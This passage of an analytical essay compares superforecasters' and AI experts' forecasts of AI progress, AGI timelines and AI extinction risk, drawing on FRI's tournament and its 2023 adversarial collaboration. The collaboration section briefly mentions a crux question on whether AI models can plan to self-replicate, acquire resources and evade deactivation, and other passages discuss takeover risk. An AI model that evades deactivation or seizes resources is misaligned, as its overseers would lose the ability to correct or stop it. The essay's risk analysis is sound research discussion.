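Epoch's review does not show that people with short timelines are better forecasters in general. The participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even this optimistic group expected only $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But it overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

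### When AI would match the superforecasters themselves

ForecastBench, which FRI runs, compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of forecasts collected from superforecasters in 2024. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who gave early dates did not think the milestone would mean much. One pointed out that with new systems tested every two weeks, some system would eventually pass by chance.

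In October 2025, the best AI model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. FRI thought the results fitted parity better than a clear AI lead, so AI may not yet have "beaten" the benchmark, but 2028 looks late as a forecast of when it will.

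Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters' results from a single point in time. In 2024, the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy prediction markets, because the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main point is sound, and FRI also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026.

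Metaculus runs a comparison without the frozen baseline, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Good Judgment cited it as evidence that the professionals lead "by a large margin." That was true in 2025, but the gap has since nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scores the top ten AI systems against ten professionals, with zero as a tie, and reports that the AI systems' score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −0.26 in summer 2026. The remaining difference is not statistically significant, although four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

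These results have persuaded at least one doubter. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters, which he did not think a year earlier. He has been working with an AI forecasting company. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He lists conditional forecasts among the things still to test.

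### The four criteria today

FRI's September 2025 scoring did not include the XPT's advanced AI question. The evidence on the question's four criteria is uneven, and some of it is indirect.

AI almost certainly meets the criterion for answering questions across diverse fields. Its scores on MMLU were high enough to surprise both groups in the XPT. The programming criterion requires a similarly high score on the interview-level problems in APPS. Models that solve a third of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, and usually complete software tasks that take an expert three hours, should be able to reach that score. But this is an inference from harder tests, and only a score on APPS would settle it.

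Better scores are much weaker evidence about whether a model would pass the two-hour adversarial Turing test. FrontierMath and METR's time horizon do not measure whether a model can pass as human for two hours. A more capable model is not necessarily more convincing, because judges may recognize it by how much it knows or how quickly it answers. Someone also has to recruit determined judges and run the conversations.

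*Montezuma's Revenge* is even further from what these benchmarks measure. The criterion limits how much practice a system may have, so winning the game after unlimited training would not count. The same system would also have to pass the other three tests. Even if a current model could do all this, a developer or researcher would have to decide it was worth demonstrating, and one of the XPT's teams doubted in 2022 that anyone would.

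## What the missed benchmarks imply for the long-range forecasts

The case for discarding the superforecasters' long-range numbers has four steps:

1. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, by more than the AI experts did.
2. The same error makes their dates for advanced AI too late.
3. They gave low estimates of AI risk because they expected advanced AI to arrive late.
4. Anyone who wants to know the risk should therefore defer to the experts.

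A critic can accept some of these steps without the others. Alexander doubted the superforecasters' date, but he thought the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after AGI arrived. If so, the superforecasters' later dates can't explain much of the difference between the groups' risk estimates.

### How strongly the results favor the AI experts

The AI experts predicted AI progress better, but the evidence is weaker than four wins out of four might suggest. One measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other group gave to it.

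For example, the experts gave the MATH result a probability of 21.4% and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, a ratio of about 2.3. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad gold are about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who started out undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should become more than 98% confident in the experts' view. But if all four results reflect the single surprise that language models improved faster than expected, together they count for about as much as one result. The combined ratio is then only about 3, and the same person should be 75% confident.

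The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a model that does better on one of these tests usually does better on the others. Even the 3 is approximate, because a strict likelihood ratio would use the probability of the exact result, and FRI's percentages probably aren't probabilities of that kind.

A likelihood ratio also compares the two groups only with each other. The experts gave less than even odds to each of the four outcomes, so they were too cautious as well, and someone who abandons the superforecasters' view for the experts' may still underestimate AI progress.

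### From three fast years to a date

Forecasters who misjudged the pace of AI over three years have probably misjudged it over a longer period too, but it is much less clear how far their dates should move. AI won Olympiad gold about ten years before the superforecasters' median forecast, and moving a 2060 forecast for advanced AI ten years earlier gives 2050. But the gold took less than a quarter of the time they had expected, and shortening the wait for advanced AI in the same proportion gives a date around 2030. The scored results don't favor either rule, and both are based on the most surprising of the four outcomes.

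Defenders of the later date can point out that the advanced AI question depends on things that exam scores don't measure. How well this defends a late forecast depends on why the forecaster made it. Progress since 2022 is strong evidence against the view that the models of the time were mostly hype. It is weaker evidence against a slowdown, which could still come, and no evidence that anyone would bother to train one system for all four tests.

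Some people with good forecasting records already expected AGI much earlier. When the XPT closed, Metaculus's median dates for its two definitions of AGI were 2028 and 2040. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years.

Samotsvety defined AGI differently, as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. It also made its forecast in January 2023, after ChatGPT came out. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1% and 31%, so forecasting skill didn't by itself lead people to late dates. The forecasts nearly agree on the probability of AGI by 2100, and the dispute is about which decade it will arrive in.

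The forecasts of whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will provide a further test, but it can favor the AI experts much more strongly than the superforecasters. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he affirms it, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favor of the AI experts. If he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or about 1.1, in favor of the superforecasters.

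### Whether late dates explain the low risk estimates

A superforecaster who came to expect AGI decades sooner would not have to adopt the experts' risk estimates as well. AI probably can't cause human extinction by 2100 unless AGI exists by then, so dividing a group's probability of AI-caused extinction by its probability of AGI gives a rough estimate of how dangerous the group thinks AGI would be. The result is about 0.5% for the superforecasters (0.38% divided by 74.8%) and about 3.4% for the AI experts (3% divided by 87%). The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' before the division and about seven times after it.

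This calculation has serious limits. The two sets of forecasts came from different samples, and only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. Dividing one median by another also doesn't give the median of what individuals believe. Finally, the calculation treats AGI in 2035 and AGI in 2095 as equally dangerous, although an earlier arrival leaves more time for something to go wrong and less time to prepare.

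The experts' estimate of extinction by 2050 is 37 times the superforecasters' before the division and 16 times after it (2.4% against 0.15%). Different expected dates explain more of the disagreement over this shorter period, but most of it remains.

In FRI's survey after the tournament, when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. Hadshar gives medians for extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, of 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. The extra century triples the superforecasters' estimate and hardly changes the experts'. So timing does seem to matter to the superforecasters, but they expect the danger to come well after AGI.

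### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found much the same thing. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI found them partly through the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

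The skeptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Everyone argued on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group. On each call, both people had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to policymakers' response rather than the skeptics' arguments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion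 would have produced agreement.

The participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organizers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the best few dozen, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

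Rosenberg and colleagues show how this would work for a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, the skeptic moves to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which widens the gap between them. If the answer is no, the concerned participant drops to 19.4% and the skeptic barely moves. When each outcome is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was, the expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or 5%.

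Most questions about AI's abilities had even less effect. One was whether AI would solve novel math problems, which the skeptics thought more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%). The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was lower if it happened, at 20% against 23.75%. After the mathematical results of 2026, this question has probably resolved as yes, although that depends on its exact criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the others to resolve in 2030. The METR question would bring the groups closer together mainly if it resolved as no, which can't happen before the deadline.

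According to the participants' own answers, faster progress on tests would have done little to settle their dispute about risk. But they may have been wrong about how much they ought to change their minds. FRI also asked about one event at a time, so the answers don't show how a long run of surprises would have affected their views.

The skeptics' low starting estimate also limits the result. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise it above 1%, because her current estimate would then already have to be above 0.1%. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but the skeptics thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

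On some longer-run questions, the two groups were close. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that the next thousand years would bring one of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

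The critics' argument is better when aimed at the centuries the skeptics expected between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that takes over from them, though the missed benchmarks are only weak evidence against such a long delay. Skeptics who misjudged the speed of AI progress may have misjudged the delay too. But they expected it because robots would lag behind software, some important tasks would still need people, and societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems. High scores in mathematics and reading have little bearing on these reasons, though they do weaken another, that AI might run out of useful training data.

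### Whether to defer to the experts

Even if the superforecasters' risk estimates are unreliable, the experts' may be too. If short-range accuracy indicated who was right about 2100, the more accurate participants should tend toward either higher or lower risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the XPT's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their long-run risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test for AI, because most of the questions were about other subjects. The AI experts were more accurate on the AI outcomes and more worried about AI, so a comparison on those questions alone might favor the higher risk estimates.

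Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The first finding can be explained without that bias, since anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans should be calm about 2024 and alarmed about 2100. The second is harder to explain without it, although many of the experts came from a community where worry about AI is common. Either way, participants who didn't make unusual short-range predictions can't claim much credit when AI progresses unusually fast.

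The choice of which experts to defer to also matters. In surveys of machine-learning researchers between 2017 and 2019, the median dates for machines that outperform people at every task ranged from 2060 to 2068, according to Hadshar. That is a harder standard than the XPT's, but someone deferring to those surveys in 2022 might well have arrived near the superforecasters' date. Within the XPT, the five AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

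*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its safety, so the survey can't show that learning about the subject makes people worried, though critics could take it to mean that the unworried don't know the arguments.

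Some XPT participants thought the others knew little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought AI was underhyped, wrote that many fellow superforecasters took its recent progress for the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, until McCluskey pointed him to existing research. The experts didn't impress McCluskey either, and he noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant complained instead about those who were concerned about AI. In his experience, most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with its serious critics.

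These are the impressions of people who had taken sides, and neither could have followed every team's discussion. McCluskey's account does fit the superforecasters' poor results on AI progress. It is less convincing as an explanation of their low risk estimates, because the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks on the subject, could summarize their opponents' arguments well and still hardly moved. (FRI had chosen them for their low estimates, though, so they may have been harder to persuade than the average superforecaster.)

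Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether past technologies are a useful guide to AI. The skeptics in the collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and some pointed out that old technologies tend to last long after people predict they will disappear. The skeptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants replied that base rates help little with something so unlike earlier inventions. They preferred the precedent of humans' arrival, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

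A similar dispute followed the XPT. Some readers argued that superforecasters' methods work in geopolitics because there are many past cases to learn from, while advanced AI has none. Others replied that AI would have to win some kind of struggle to wipe out humanity, and that superforecasters probably understand conflict better than software developers do. The missed benchmarks count against one use of history, the inference that AI would disappoint again because it had so often disappointed before. They don't show whether human extinction should be compared with the spread of past technologies or with the extinction of the mammoths.

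For some decisions, the choice between the two groups matters less than one would expect from the eightfold difference in their extinction estimates. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. They differed on how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on these threats. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI, while the experts gave the most to AI.
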